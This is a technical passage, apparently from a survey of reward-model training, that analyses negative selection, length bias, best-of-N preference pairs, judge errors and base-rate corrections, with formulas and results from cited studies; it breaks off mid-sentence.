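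The usual method labels each step of a solution by continuing from it many times and counting how often the continuations reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues labeled their data in 84% less time than this method takes. A model trained on their labels scored 58.8 on PRMBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning, compared with 38.8 for the usual labels. Their method requires a known correct answer.

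### Rewards that recognise the author

Rejected examples written by a language model are common and easy to get, but Li and colleagues avoid them because a model's caption differs from a person's in much more than accuracy. To test the effect of using them, they trained a reward model to score a person's caption above the policy's own caption of the same image. It picked the preferred response on the benchmark 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

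The model also chose worse captions than random selection did. Given 16 captions of an image, it picked one that mentioned an absent object 41% to 43% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 37% to 41% for random picks. According to Li and colleagues, the model had learned to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Language models wrote both responses in each of the benchmark's pairs, and the responses with features that suggested a human author tended to be the ones judges liked less.

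A second experiment supports this explanation. It used the policy's caption as the positive and an edited copy of that caption as the negative, and the score was 68.9%. Because the policy wrote both captions, authorship could not help distinguish them.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, train a model to recognise authors on purpose. Their method, called POLAR, starts from the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives

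$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

so the reward that turns an initial policy into a target policy $\pi^*$ is the log density ratio of the two. If the target policy is one worth imitating, everything that distinguishes it from the initial policy belongs in the reward, including its style.

POLAR's reward model takes a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response as input. In the first stage of training, the chosen candidate comes from the same language model as the reference, and the rejected one comes from a different language model. If the reference is enough to identify the model that generated it, the ideal score is the log ratio of the candidate's probability under that model to its average probability under the others. This differs slightly from the ratio in the derivation, because the rejected candidates come from a varied collection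 of models rather than from the policy that the reward will later train.

In the second stage, people rank three responses from a single model. The best becomes the reference, and the reward model is trained to score the second above the third. Because the responses share a source, this stage teaches the reward model which differences people care about.

Dou and colleagues used the reward to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, and its average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 63.2. The score reached 60.8 without the first stage, and 59.7 without the first stage or the references. Recognising authors therefore added about 2.4 points at this size. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the same reference responses left the score at 56.4, so the references alone don't explain the gain.

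These results are compatible with the 36% figure. POLAR gets an example of the desired author's writing each time it scores a response, and training on human rankings corrects how much weight it gives to different features. The caption model learned a single standard for "human" writing and applied it to pairs in which neither response was written by a human. Recognising the author is useful when the responses to be scored differ in the same ways as the authors' writing did in training.

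### Length and style

Length can affect a reward in two ways, which need different remedies. In one, shown by the running example with the terse model, padded answers score high because they are rarer among the negatives. A perfect network with unlimited data would learn the same thing. Only different negatives, or a correction for their source, would change it.

Length can still affect the reward when the positives and negatives have the same overall mix of lengths. Li and colleagues construct a counterexample, retold here with invented content. Half the responses on each side are factual answers and half are essays. Among the positives, 80% of the factual answers are short and 80% of the essays are long. Among the negatives, 80% of the factual answers are long and 80% of the essays are short. Each side is therefore half short and half long, but a short factual answer is four times as common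 among the positives, which adds 1.39 to its score, and a long one loses the same amount. To remove the effect of length, the two sides must have the same mix of lengths within each kind of content.

A real network can also learn a length preference that is hardly present in the data, as Li and colleagues' reward models did. A caption and its own edit usually have the same length, but captions of different images don't, and the loss doesn't force the effects of comparing them to average out to zero. Whether the reward then favors longer or shorter text depends on how the network represents text.

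The correlation between score and length was −0.57 for the 2-billion-parameter model and +0.44 for the 8-billion-parameter one. In a benchmark category on safety and bias, the smaller model was right 99.8% of the time and the larger one 18.7%. Li and colleagues consider these results an artifact of length and leave the category out when they compare models. Without this category and the visual questions, the larger model scores 65.8% and the smaller one 60.2%.

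Training on pairs of equal-length responses therefore doesn't prevent the reward from depending on length. One way to remove that dependence would be to add pairs in which, for every kind of content, the longer response is preferred as often as the shorter one. Style is harder to balance this way because no single number measures it.

### Hard and easy negatives

Practitioners often prefer *hard* negatives, which closely resemble the positives, because *easy* negatives leave a large gap between the two distributions (a "density chasm") and let a network rely on crude features to tell them apart.

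Fan and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 7.7 points when they allowed passages to break mid-sentence, but by 0.8 when they cut only at sentence boundaries. They attribute the gap to how hard the continuations in a batch are to tell apart. Cutting only at sentence boundaries discards many passages, so the continuations mostly come from unrelated documents. Allowing breaks mid-sentence leaves many neighbouring passages from the same document, which are harder to distinguish. But difficulty may not be the only cause, because the two procedures differ in other ways. For example, a continuation that starts mid-sentence has to fit the grammar of the beginning, which could teach the model something or reveal which continuation is correct.

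Li and colleagues varied difficulty more cleanly by changing one word in each caption, three words, or every word they could edit (13.6 on average). With more edits, training accuracy rose from 82% to 99.6%, so the task became almost as easy as rejecting a caption of the wrong image. But neither benchmark score changed by more than 0.8 points. Mismatched captions and heavily edited ones are both easy negatives, yet only the mismatched ones made the reward worse than no training. In this case at least, how the rejected caption differed from the preferred one mattered more than how easy the difference was to detect.

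A hard negative can be so similar to the positives that it is just as good. For example, two neighbouring passages from one document may both continue a third sensibly. In the extreme case, the negatives have the same distribution as the positives, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and every response scores 0. Hard negatives also cover only the faults that someone thought to include, so examples with changed colours and numbers provide no information about rudeness.

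Judged pairs cover more faults, but they can be too hard for a small reward model. Li and colleagues trained the same linear layer on 15,000 pairs from a public dataset of AI judgements, and it scored only 55% on new pairs of the same kind. On the benchmark's main categories it scored 54.4%, against 57.4% to 58.4% with the same number of edited pairs. The edited captions were more than twice as long as the judged responses, so the models trained on them saw more text. Training the whole network on the judged pairs raised the benchmark score to 61.3%.

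### The policy's own errors

A reward trained with edited captions as the rejected examples measures how much a response looks like an original rather than an edited copy. A policy doesn't make its mistakes by replacing one word in a correct caption, so this distinction may not be the one that matters for its outputs.

Li and colleagues checked this by mixing captions that contained a single planted error with the policy's real ones. Their reward models scored the original above its corrupted copy at least 93% of the time. The models didn't prefer originals to copies with a harmless edit, so they were responding to the error and not just to the tampering. But the penalty for an error was only 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of scores among the policy's captions. Score differences between real captions were often larger than this penalty, so the models could not identify the most truthful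 of the 16.

They then changed only the training pairs. The policy generated several responses to each prompt, and an automatic checker marked them right or wrong. A new linear layer was trained on 3,462 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response. Both responses in a pair come from the same source and answer the same prompt, as they do when one is an edit of the other, but the errors are ones the policy makes on its own.

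The captions that this reward selected mentioned absent objects 32% of the time on average, 5.1 percentage points less often than the policy's default captions. On captions that the reward had not trained on, the improvement was 4.1 points. Always selecting the best caption in each group would have lowered the rate to about 8%, so most of the possible improvement remained. The program that labelled the training pairs also measured these results, and it checks only a fixed list of objects. Li and colleagues accept that these results don't establish greater truthfulness in general.

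On VL-RewardBench, the new reward scored 61.5%, while the one trained on edits scored 67.9%. The benchmark contains other models' responses and errors that annotators selected, which are closer to the edits than to this policy's mistakes. 70% of the new pairs concerned right and wrong answers to questions, so many of the benchmark's categories had little training data.

The loss on the benchmark may be avoidable. With the 4-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues took the reward trained on edits and trained it further on 2,400 pairs of the policy's own responses. Its score rose slightly, from 68.0% to 69.0%, while a reward trained only on the new pairs scored 61.6%. But they note that 2,400 pairs were too few for training to reach its optimum, so the edits still accounted for much of the behaviour of the reward trained on both.

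## Rewards learned from best-of-N data

Developers who build pairs from a policy's own responses usually sample $N > 2$ responses to a prompt and have a judge pick the best, which becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is either picked at random from the rest or the worst of them. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on best-against-worst pairs.

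The recipe is still in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an open-weight OpenAI model scores four samples per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring samples form the pair. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar pipeline with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Both teams use the pairs for DPO, but they filter them by length differently. The LLM-jp team drops pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. The Cantonese team keeps only pairs in which the chosen response has the longer final answer, so a reward that measured only the length of the final answer would order all of its pairs correctly.

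In their paper on best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues work out which reward a model learns from such preference pairs. A larger $N$ gives a better chosen response, but they find that it also has a drawback.

### The target when the rejected response is independent

The calculation is easiest if the rejected response is a separate draw from the pool. The chosen and rejected responses are then independent, and the target is the log ratio of the best-of-N distribution to the pool distribution, plus an offset that depends only on the prompt.

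Let $F(y)$ be the share of the pool that the judge ranks below $y$, and suppose the pool is so varied that ties and repeats never occur. A response is the best of its set if the other $N-1$ all rank below it, which has probability $F^{N-1}$. One response in $N$ is the best of its set. Being the best therefore works like an approval with probability $F^{N-1}$ and a base rate of $1/N$, and the earlier formula for approved responses against the whole pool gives

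$$r(y) = \log\frac{F(y)^{N-1}}{1/N} = \log N + (N-1)\log F(y).$$

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a second, separate set of $N$, the same argument with $1-F$ in place of $F$ gives its density, and the target becomes

$$r(y) = (N-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)}.$$

Here are the scores of a response in the middle of the pool and of one that beats 90% of it:

| Rejected response | $N$ | Score at $F=0.5$ | Score at $F=0.9$ | Gap |
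|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 4 | −0.69 | 1.07 | 1.8 |
| Random draw | 16 | −7.62 | 1.19 | 8.8 |
| Worst of another set | 4 | 0 | 6.59 | 6.6 |
| Worst of another set | 16 | 0 | 32.96 | 33.0 |

Both targets rank responses in the judge's order, because $F$ rises with the judge's ranking. But the gaps between target values depend only on the responses' ranks in the pool and on $N$. So the gap between these two responses is the same whether they are almost equally good or one is excellent and the other useless.

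Raising $N$ from 4 to 16 multiplies every reward gap by five without adding any information about quality. For a policy trained on the reward, this has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by five. With a random draw as the rejected response and $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better response against the middling one by 5.8 at $N=4$ and by about 6,700 at $N=16$. If the pool is also the reference policy, the best policy is exactly the best-of-N distribution. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) proves a similar equivalence between best-of-N sampling and RLHF with a transformed reward.

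The random-draw target has a ceiling of $\log N$, which compresses the gaps near the top, as it did for approvals against the whole pool. At $N=4$, the gap between the 10th percentile and the median is 4.8, while the gap between the median and the 90th percentile is 1.8. With the worst-of-N target, both gaps are 6.6.

The running example has only three responses, so repeats are common and the probabilities need a direct count. Suppose a judge always ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. With the original pool, the best of four draws is *c* only if all four are *c*, which has probability $0.3^4$, or 0.008. It is *a* unless no draw is *a*, which gives $1-0.8^4$, or 0.59. Dividing by the pool's probabilities and taking logarithms gives these scores against a random draw:

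| Response | Original pool, $N=4$ | Original pool, $N=16$ | Less padded pool, $N=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, accurate and short | 1.08 | 1.58 | 0.48 |
| *b*, accurate and padded | −0.22 | −2.88 | −1.74 |
| *c*, wrong | −3.61 | −18.06 | −3.61 |

The lead of *a* over *b* is 1.3, 4.5 or 2.2, although the judge is the same each time.

### Why the practical recipe has no finite target

In practice, both responses come from the same set of $N$. If the judge makes no mistakes, the better response in any given pair is always the chosen one, so the log-odds are infinite, as they were for edited pairs. Pukdee and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the class of reward models. Reward gaps grow until the network's limits, a penalty on its weights or the end of training stops them.

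The independent version has finite log-odds gaps only because some of its pairs are reversed. A random draw from the pool beats the best of $N$ other draws with probability $1/(N+1)$, which is 20% at $N=4$ and 6% at $N=16$. When the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set, a reversal requires every response in one set to rank below every response in the other, which happens once in 70 pairs at $N=4$ and once in 601 million at $N=16$. No real dataset could therefore accurately estimate the gap of 33 in the table, which assumes unlimited data.

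Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always beats another, the reward gap between them is infinite and the best policy never produces the loser, however large $\beta$ is. The same can happen when judges prefer a response only 80% of the time, because a handful of comparisons may all favour it. They argue that RLHF often avoids this because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits the data. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The size of a reward gap learned from best-of-N data may therefore depend on how long the reward model was trained.

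To compare the practical and independent versions, Pukdee and colleagues restrict both to the same convex class of reward models with bounded scores, so that each has a finite best fit. The average squared difference between the two fits' score gaps is at most a constant divided by $N-1$ when the rejected response is random, and at most a constant times $\rho^N$, with $\rho$ below 1, when the rejected response is the worst.

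The second rate can be much faster, depending on $\rho$, which is one minus the probability of the pool's single best or single worst response, whichever is rarer. In the running example $\rho$ is 0.8, so $\rho^{16}$ is about 0.03. The single best long answer to a real prompt might turn up once in billions of samples, and then $\rho^N$ stays close to 1 for any practical $N$. The independent target's gaps grow in proportion to $N-1$, so at large $N$ the two fits may be close partly because both have reached the bound on the scores.

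### Margin and connectivity

With limited data, a reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even if the target ranks them correctly. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues relate this risk to two quantities. The *margin* of a pair is the gap between its two target scores. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the order is correct.

*Connectivity* measures how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter later. Write $\Delta f$ for the difference between a reward function $f$'s scores for the two responses in a pair. Connectivity is then

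$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]},$$

where $f$ and $g$ range over all the functions the reward model could learn. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, some two functions nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, and the data can hardly tell them apart. When every item has its own free score, $\lambda$ corresponds to the Fiedler value of the network of comparisons, a standard measure of how hard it is to cut a network in two.

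A larger $N$ widens the margins, roughly in proportion. It also concentrates the comparisons on extreme responses. For best-against-worst pairs from the original pool in the running example, after discarding sets of four or more identical draws (or two, at $N=2$), the pairs divide as follows:

| $N$ | *a* with *b* | *b* with *c* | *a* with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 48% | 19% |
| 4 | 19% | 37% | 44% |
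| 16 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 97% |

At $N=16$, a dataset of 10,000 pairs would contain about 33 that compare the short accurate answer with the padded one. A real network could easily learn to recognise wrong answers from the other pairs but learn nothing reliable about padding.

With best-against-random pairs, the best response is still compared with all the others as $N$ grows, although the others are rarely compared with each other. These comparisons form a star, which stays connected, so $\lambda$ need not fall to zero. This is an advantage over best-against-worst pairs, whose comparisons shrink to a single link.

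Pukdee and colleagues give an accuracy guarantee that combines the two effects for the version with an independent random draw. Its error term is proportional to $1/(N^2\lambda)$ times a factor that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. A large $N$ should help most when there are few pairs, because it widens the margins. With many pairs, estimates are already precise, and a smaller $N$ requires less generation and covers more comparisons.

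### Testing the trade-off

In the earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues tested margin and connectivity separately, using 16 artificial items with known true scores. To change the margins alone, they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ranks, which kept the order but removed the smallest gaps. Reward models then ordered the items more accurately, especially when trained on few pairs, and the gain was largest for pairs whose original scores were close.

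The experiments changed connectivity by keeping the scores and varying the rejected items from very poor to very good. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the rejected items to maximise connectivity helped when margins were large but made little difference when they were small.

Pukdee and colleagues found the predicted crossover for best-of-N data in a similar artificial setting with independent random draws. Larger values of $N$ gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs, but with 8,192 pairs or more, $N=2$ was at least as accurate as any larger $N$. At 131,072 pairs, it was up to 10 points more accurate than $N=8$.

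Pukdee and colleagues then used prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset covering many kinds of request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the responses, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model, served as the judge. The new reward model was a linear layer on top of a frozen Llama model. Training on 2,048 pairs at $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at $N=2$, but $N=2$ needed only 16,384 generated responses instead of 32,768. A larger $N$ again helped when pairs were few. With more pairs, $N=2$ matched the larger $N$ but, unlike before, did not overtake it. They suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs don't cover all possible responses evenly. Pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when pairs were few, and about as well when there were many.

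They conclude that developers should use a large $N$ when labels are scarce, but this depends on what counts as a label. They count finding the best of $N$ as about $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but this is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes $N-1$ comparisons in total. At $N=16$, the 2,048 pairs would therefore need 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 at $N=2$. The larger $N$ saves labelling effort only if picking the best of 16 takes less than four times as long as picking the better of two. That may be true of images, which people can scan quickly, but it seems less likely for long answers.

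### Changing the pool on purpose

The target gap between two responses grows with the share of the pool ranked between them, so a developer can widen particular gaps by changing what the pool contains. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 512 best-against-random pairs at $N=4$. They made responses in one 30-percentile band of the judge's ranking more or less common and measured accuracy on three kinds of data.

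The result was clearest for safety, where the important comparisons are between harmful and acceptable answers. Adding low-ranked responses raised accuracy the most, while adding high-ranked ones lowered it substantially. This fits the theory if the extra responses fall between harmful and acceptable in quality.

For grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose when Pukdee and colleagues removed middle-ranked responses and fell when they added top-ranked ones. The generator was already strong, with responses that had judge scores of around 25, about the same as the correct solutions in the test. The incorrect solutions averaged about 15, so adding even better responses left a smaller share of the pool scoring between the incorrect and correct solutions. For general requests, accuracy fell when they added responses from the middle and upper ranks and rose when they removed them, which they attribute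 to a more even spread of scores. This explanation is more tentative because the score distributions for the best and worst pools differed only slightly.

Existing datasets also differ in margin and connectivity. In the earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback pairs that Skywork had labelled.

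| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins but scores higher than the two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have much lower connectivity to these general test pairs. UltraFeedback scores highest and has large margins and fairly high connectivity, but it also has the advantage of matching the test. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and HH-RLHF scores slightly lower than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having larger margins and higher connectivity, though the gap is about as large as chance could explain.

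### When the judge makes mistakes

The theory assumes that the judge always identifies the best response. A reward model used as the judge satisfies this in a narrow sense, because it gives the same response the same score every time. But "best" then means whatever that model scores highest, so the new reward also learns that model's mistakes.

The experiments could not detect such mistakes. In the UltraFeedback test, Skywork both selected the training pairs and labelled the test pairs. In the mathematics test, where the right answers are known, Skywork's scores for correct and incorrect solutions overlapped substantially. Pukdee and colleagues kept only test pairs in which Skywork scored the correct solution at least 2 points higher, which removed the pairs Skywork got wrong.

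Random mistakes have a different and partly useful effect, because they provide information about the size of the gap between responses that a perfect judge's labels lack. Suppose the judge picks from each set by the Luce rule, with the strengths of 4, 1.5 and 0.25 used earlier for *a*, *b* and *c*. In any set with one copy of each, the judge picks *a* 2.67 times as often as *b*, regardless of the other responses in the set. Pairing the judge's pick with a random other response as the rejected one preserves this ratio, so the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the latent gap of 0.98 for every $N$ and every pool.

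Pairing the best response with the worst as the rejected one distorts the learned reward gap between them. Suppose the judge ranks three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, by picking the best and then the better of the remaining two. Among rankings where *a* and *b* are first and last, in either order, *a* is first 87% of the time, compared with 73% when the judge compares *a* and *b* directly.

An unreliable judge's labels are more accurate when each pair consists of the best and worst of many responses. Pace and colleagues used a judge that agreed with people on 72.5% of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They added its labels to human data and trained new reward models. With $N=2$, the reward model's accuracy on human comparisons fell from 70.9% to 70.2%, since the judge had to label many close pairs. Pairing the best and worst of 64 samples raised accuracy to 72.5%. Pairing the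 best with a random sample lowered it to 69.5%, although that reward model was better than the original at picking the best of 64 summaries. They warn that using a very large $N$ could favor responses that exploit the judge's errors, but they saw no sign of this up to 64.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that performance declined when they trained policies with DPO on best-against-worst pairs and raised the number of samples from 5 to 200. Less extreme pairs worked better. For one Llama model, pairing a chosen response about two standard deviations above the average score with a rejected one about two below it gave a 48.2% win rate on an instruction-following test, about 3 points higher than best-against-worst pairs. Best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. Poor connectivity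 or judge errors on unusual responses could also explain the decline, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

Their remedy is to pair the best of all the samples with the worst of only five, which keeps the rejected response from becoming too extreme. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating a large set of candidates and choosing which pairs to label, so that the developer controls the comparisons directly instead of through $N$.

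## How approval rates shift the score

In a dataset of pairs, half of the responses to every prompt are positives, because each pair has one winner and one loser. Approvals of single responses need not be balanced this way. An approval classifier's score includes the log-odds of the base rate of approval, which can change between training and deployment, vary from prompt to prompt, or depend on which users give feedback.

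### One rate for all prompts

Developers often train an approval classifier on a richer mix of positives than real traffic contains. Correcting the score for deployment means subtracting the log-odds of the training rate and adding those of the new one:

$$r_{\text{use}}(y) = r_{\text{train}}(y) - \log\frac{\rho_{\text{train}}}{1-\rho_{\text{train}}} + \log\frac{\rho_{\text{use}}}{1-\rho_{\text{use}}}.$$

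Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives predicts a 0.90 chance of approval for a response, but users in deployment approve only 5% of responses. The overall log-odds of approval are 0 in the training data and −2.94 in deployment, so the corrected score falls from 2.20 to −0.75, which corresponds to a 0.32 chance of approval. For Meta's heart classifier, trained on data with a hundred times the natural share of hearts, the correction is −4.71, so a predicted 50% chance of a heart corresponds to about 0.9% in real traffic.

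The correction is the same for every response, so it doesn't change their order or the gaps between their scores. It matters when someone reads the score as a probability or compares it with a threshold. Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* that changing the base rate has the same effect on the best classifier as changing the relative weight of false positives and false negatives. Either change only moves the threshold. In the example, a filter meant to pass responses with at least an even chance of approval in deployment needs a threshold of 0.95 on the balanced classifier's output.

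All this assumes that approved and disapproved responses each have the same distribution in training and deployment, and that only their proportions differ. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, shows that only the ratio of the two densities has to stay the same, which is a slightly weaker condition. Discarding negatives at random satisfies it, but a change of policy usually doesn't. When the policy in the running example pads less, the base rate rises from 0.52 to 0.60, yet raters still approve *a* 80% of the time. The correction would add 0.33 to every score and wrongly predict 85% approval for *a*. A developer therefore needs to know why the rate changed as well as by how much.

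If the new rate is unknown, it can sometimes be estimated from unlabelled responses. The simplest method that Tasche analyses uses a classifier's known error rates. If the classifier flags 80% of positives and 10% of negatives, and then flags 24% of the new responses, the new base rate $q$ solves $0.8q+0.1(1-q)=0.24$, which gives 20%. This method depends on the same condition as before. In the running example, a classifier that flags only *a* catches 31% of approved draws and 8% of disapproved ones. With the less padded pool, it flags 60% of all draws, and the formula gives a base rate of 230%. Impossible values can come from poor estimates of the error rates, but Tasche notes that they can also mean the condition has failed.

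### Rates that differ by prompt

Suppose users approve 90% of a chatbot's writing answers and 30% of its coding answers. The log-odds of these rates are 2.20 and −0.85, so the scores of writing answers start about 3.0 higher. A writing answer that is half as common among approved writing answers as among disapproved ones has a 0.82 chance of approval, while a coding answer that is four times as common among approved coding answers as among disapproved ones has a 0.63 chance.

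Whether that is a bias depends on what the score is for. The prompt offset is useful for deciding which answers a human should check first, because the coding answer is more likely to disappoint the user. But someone collecting good answers to train on should prefer the coding answer, which is good for its kind, and picking by score would fill the collection with mediocre writing instead.

The reason for the gap matters too. The chatbot may be bad at coding, or programmers may be harder to please. Either would produce the same approval rates, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which is true.

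A large offset can also make a useless reward model look accurate. If half the prompts are about writing and half about coding, a classifier that just recognises code is right 80% of the time. Measuring accuracy within each prompt would reveal this, but most logs contain only one answer per prompt.

### Why the pairwise loss avoids the problem

Ma and Collins found a closely related problem in language modelling, where $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next word. The model gives each word a score $s(x,y)$, and the word's probability is

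$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{s(x,y')}.$$

The *normaliser* $Z(x)$ is slow to compute, so researchers train with NCE instead. In the binary form, a classifier labels each word as real or noise, with a single constant standing in for $\log Z(x)$. In the ranking form, the model sees the real word $y_0$ together with $K$ noise words for the same context and has to pick out the real one. The loss is

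$$-\log\frac{e^{\bar s(x,y_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K} e^{\bar s(x,y_k)}}, \qquad \bar s(x,y)=s(x,y)-\log p_{\text{noise}}(y).$$

Any part of the score that depends only on $x$ cancels between the top and bottom of this fraction. Ma and Collins prove that if some setting of the model gives the right probabilities, the ranking form is consistent, meaning that its estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. The binary form also needs $Z(x)$ to be the same for every context, or a score flexible enough to absorb the differences.

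Their counterexample has two equally common contexts and two words. In the first context, the words have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. In the second, each has probability 1/2. The model has only two weights, one for the first word in the first context and one that the other three combinations share. Weights of 1 and 3 reproduce the probabilities exactly, but the normalisers are then 4 in the first context and 6 in the second. The binary classifier cannot represent that difference, so it gives the three combinations with the shared weight the average of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 7/12. Its estimated odds of the first word against the second in the first context are therefore 1/4 to 7/12, or 3 to 7. The true odds are 1 to 3, and more data would not correct the error. The ranking form compares words only within a context, so it recovers the true odds.

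With one noise sample, the ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair. The binary loss corresponds to the single-response loss of an approval classifier, with the prompt's approval rate acting as the normaliser. The classifier learns the correct score differences between responses if the network can represent how approval rates vary across prompts. Otherwise, that variation distorts the differences.

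Here is how bad that can get. Suppose a policy pads 80% of its writing answers and 20% of its coding answers, and that users prefer short answers in both cases:

| Answer | Approval, writing | Approval, coding | Approval, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 94% | 32% | 44% |
| Padded | 89% | 22% | 76% |

The overall approval rates are still 90% for writing and 30% for coding. A classifier that can't tell the two topics apart learns the last column and scores padded answers 1.36 higher than short ones, because most padded answers are in writing, where users approve more often. A pairwise model that also can't tell the topics apart, but is trained on approved and disapproved answers to the same prompt, would score short answers higher, because users approve them more often in both topics.

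Any real network can distinguish code from prose, but it may be less reliable at detecting finer differences, such as how hard a question is or how demanding the people who ask it tend to be. Ma and Collins tried giving each context its own offset, which makes the binary form consistent. In simulations, however, the error grew with the number of contexts because there were more offsets to estimate. Most chat prompts occur only once, so a reward model has to predict the offset from the text.

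Large networks may be fairly good at keeping their normalisers nearly constant. Ma and Collins trained language models of three sizes on a standard corpus of English text. With the most noise samples, the binary form did slightly better than the ranking form at all three sizes, and they suggest this was because the networks were flexible enough to keep the normalisers nearly constant. When they added a penalty that pushes the normalisers towards a constant, the ranking form did better for the two larger models.

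The parallel with reward models is incomplete. A language model's normaliser can be calculated from its scores, because probabilities must add up to 1. A prompt's approval rate depends on users and has no such constraint, so once a pairwise loss discards it, it can't be recovered from the scores. The ranking form also needs at least two responses to the same prompt, while noise words are always available.

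### Shifts and weights for thumbs-up data

Several methods train a policy on single ratings without a separate reward model. Like DPO, they use $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score. This score can include only a small prompt offset, because a policy can't make every answer to a prompt more likely.

In *Binary Classifier Optimization* (BCO), Jung and colleagues treat this score as the log-odds of an approval classifier. They justify it by comparing the losses on a thumbs-up response with score $r^+$ and a thumbs-down response with score $r^-$:

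$$\big(1+e^{-r^+}\big)\big(1+e^{r^-}\big) = 1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)} + e^{-r^+}+e^{r^-}.$$

The logarithm of the left side is the sum of the two single-response losses. On the right, the logarithm of the first two terms alone is the pairwise loss. The last two terms make the sum always exceed the pairwise loss, so reducing the sum lowers an upper bound on the pairwise loss. Subtracting the same number $\delta$ from both scores does not change the pairwise loss but can shrink the excess, which is smallest when $\delta$ is halfway between the two scores. BCO sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average scores of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses.

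This *reward shift* adds the constant the classifier lacks, but the constant is the same for every prompt. If every writing answer had a 90% chance of approval, none should become more likely, so all their scores should be 0 and $\delta$ would have to be −2.20. If every coding answer had a 30% chance, $\delta$ would have to be 0.85.

BCO therefore reweights the disapprovals by the prompt ratio, $p_+(x)/p_-(x)$, described earlier. With equal traffic in the two topics, writing makes up 75% of the approvals and 12.5% of the disapprovals, so a thumbs-down on a writing answer gets a weight of 6, while one on a coding answer gets 0.29. Each topic then makes up the same share of the weighted disapprovals as of the approvals, and the target becomes the log density ratio within the prompt. The writing answer from before drops to −0.69, and the coding answer now scores higher, at 1.39. Jung and colleagues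 use a prompt classifier's odds as the weights, which equal the ratio only if the data contain as many thumbs-up as thumbs-down. Otherwise every weight is off by the same factor, which shifts the base rate without favouring either topic.

The test of the reweighting used thumbs-up examples for prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations and thumbs-down examples for prompts from a collection of standard language tasks. It varied the share of the data in which a prompt had both a good and a bad answer. When that share was a quarter, training without the reweighting made a 1.6-billion-parameter model worse at the tasks that supplied the thumbs-down examples. With the reweighting, the model improved at every share tested.

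In a more realistic simulation, Jung and colleagues converted ratings of GPT-3.5's answers to thumbs-up for the top score and thumbs-down for the rest. The plain classifier loss produced a policy that beat GPT-3.5's answers 12.2% of the time. The reward shift raised this to 13.8%, the reweighting to 14.8%, and both together to 16.2%. It is less certain that the gain from reweighting comes from the density ratio. Weighting examples by the prompt classifier's uncertainty, which lacks the density ratio's justification, also beat no weighting. Applying the inverse ratio to the thumbs-up examples, which should balance the topics equally well, gave the best result on one dataset but a worse result than no weighting on another.

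Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) handles unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples by weighting them with $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, respectively. *KTO* (2024) recommends making the total weight of the desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ would be between 10 and 15.

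In a logistic loss, such weights would only add a constant between 2.30 and 2.71 to every score. In KTO they do something more drastic, because its loss uses the logistic function without the logarithm. For a response that a fraction $\eta$ of raters approve, the average loss is, up to a constant,

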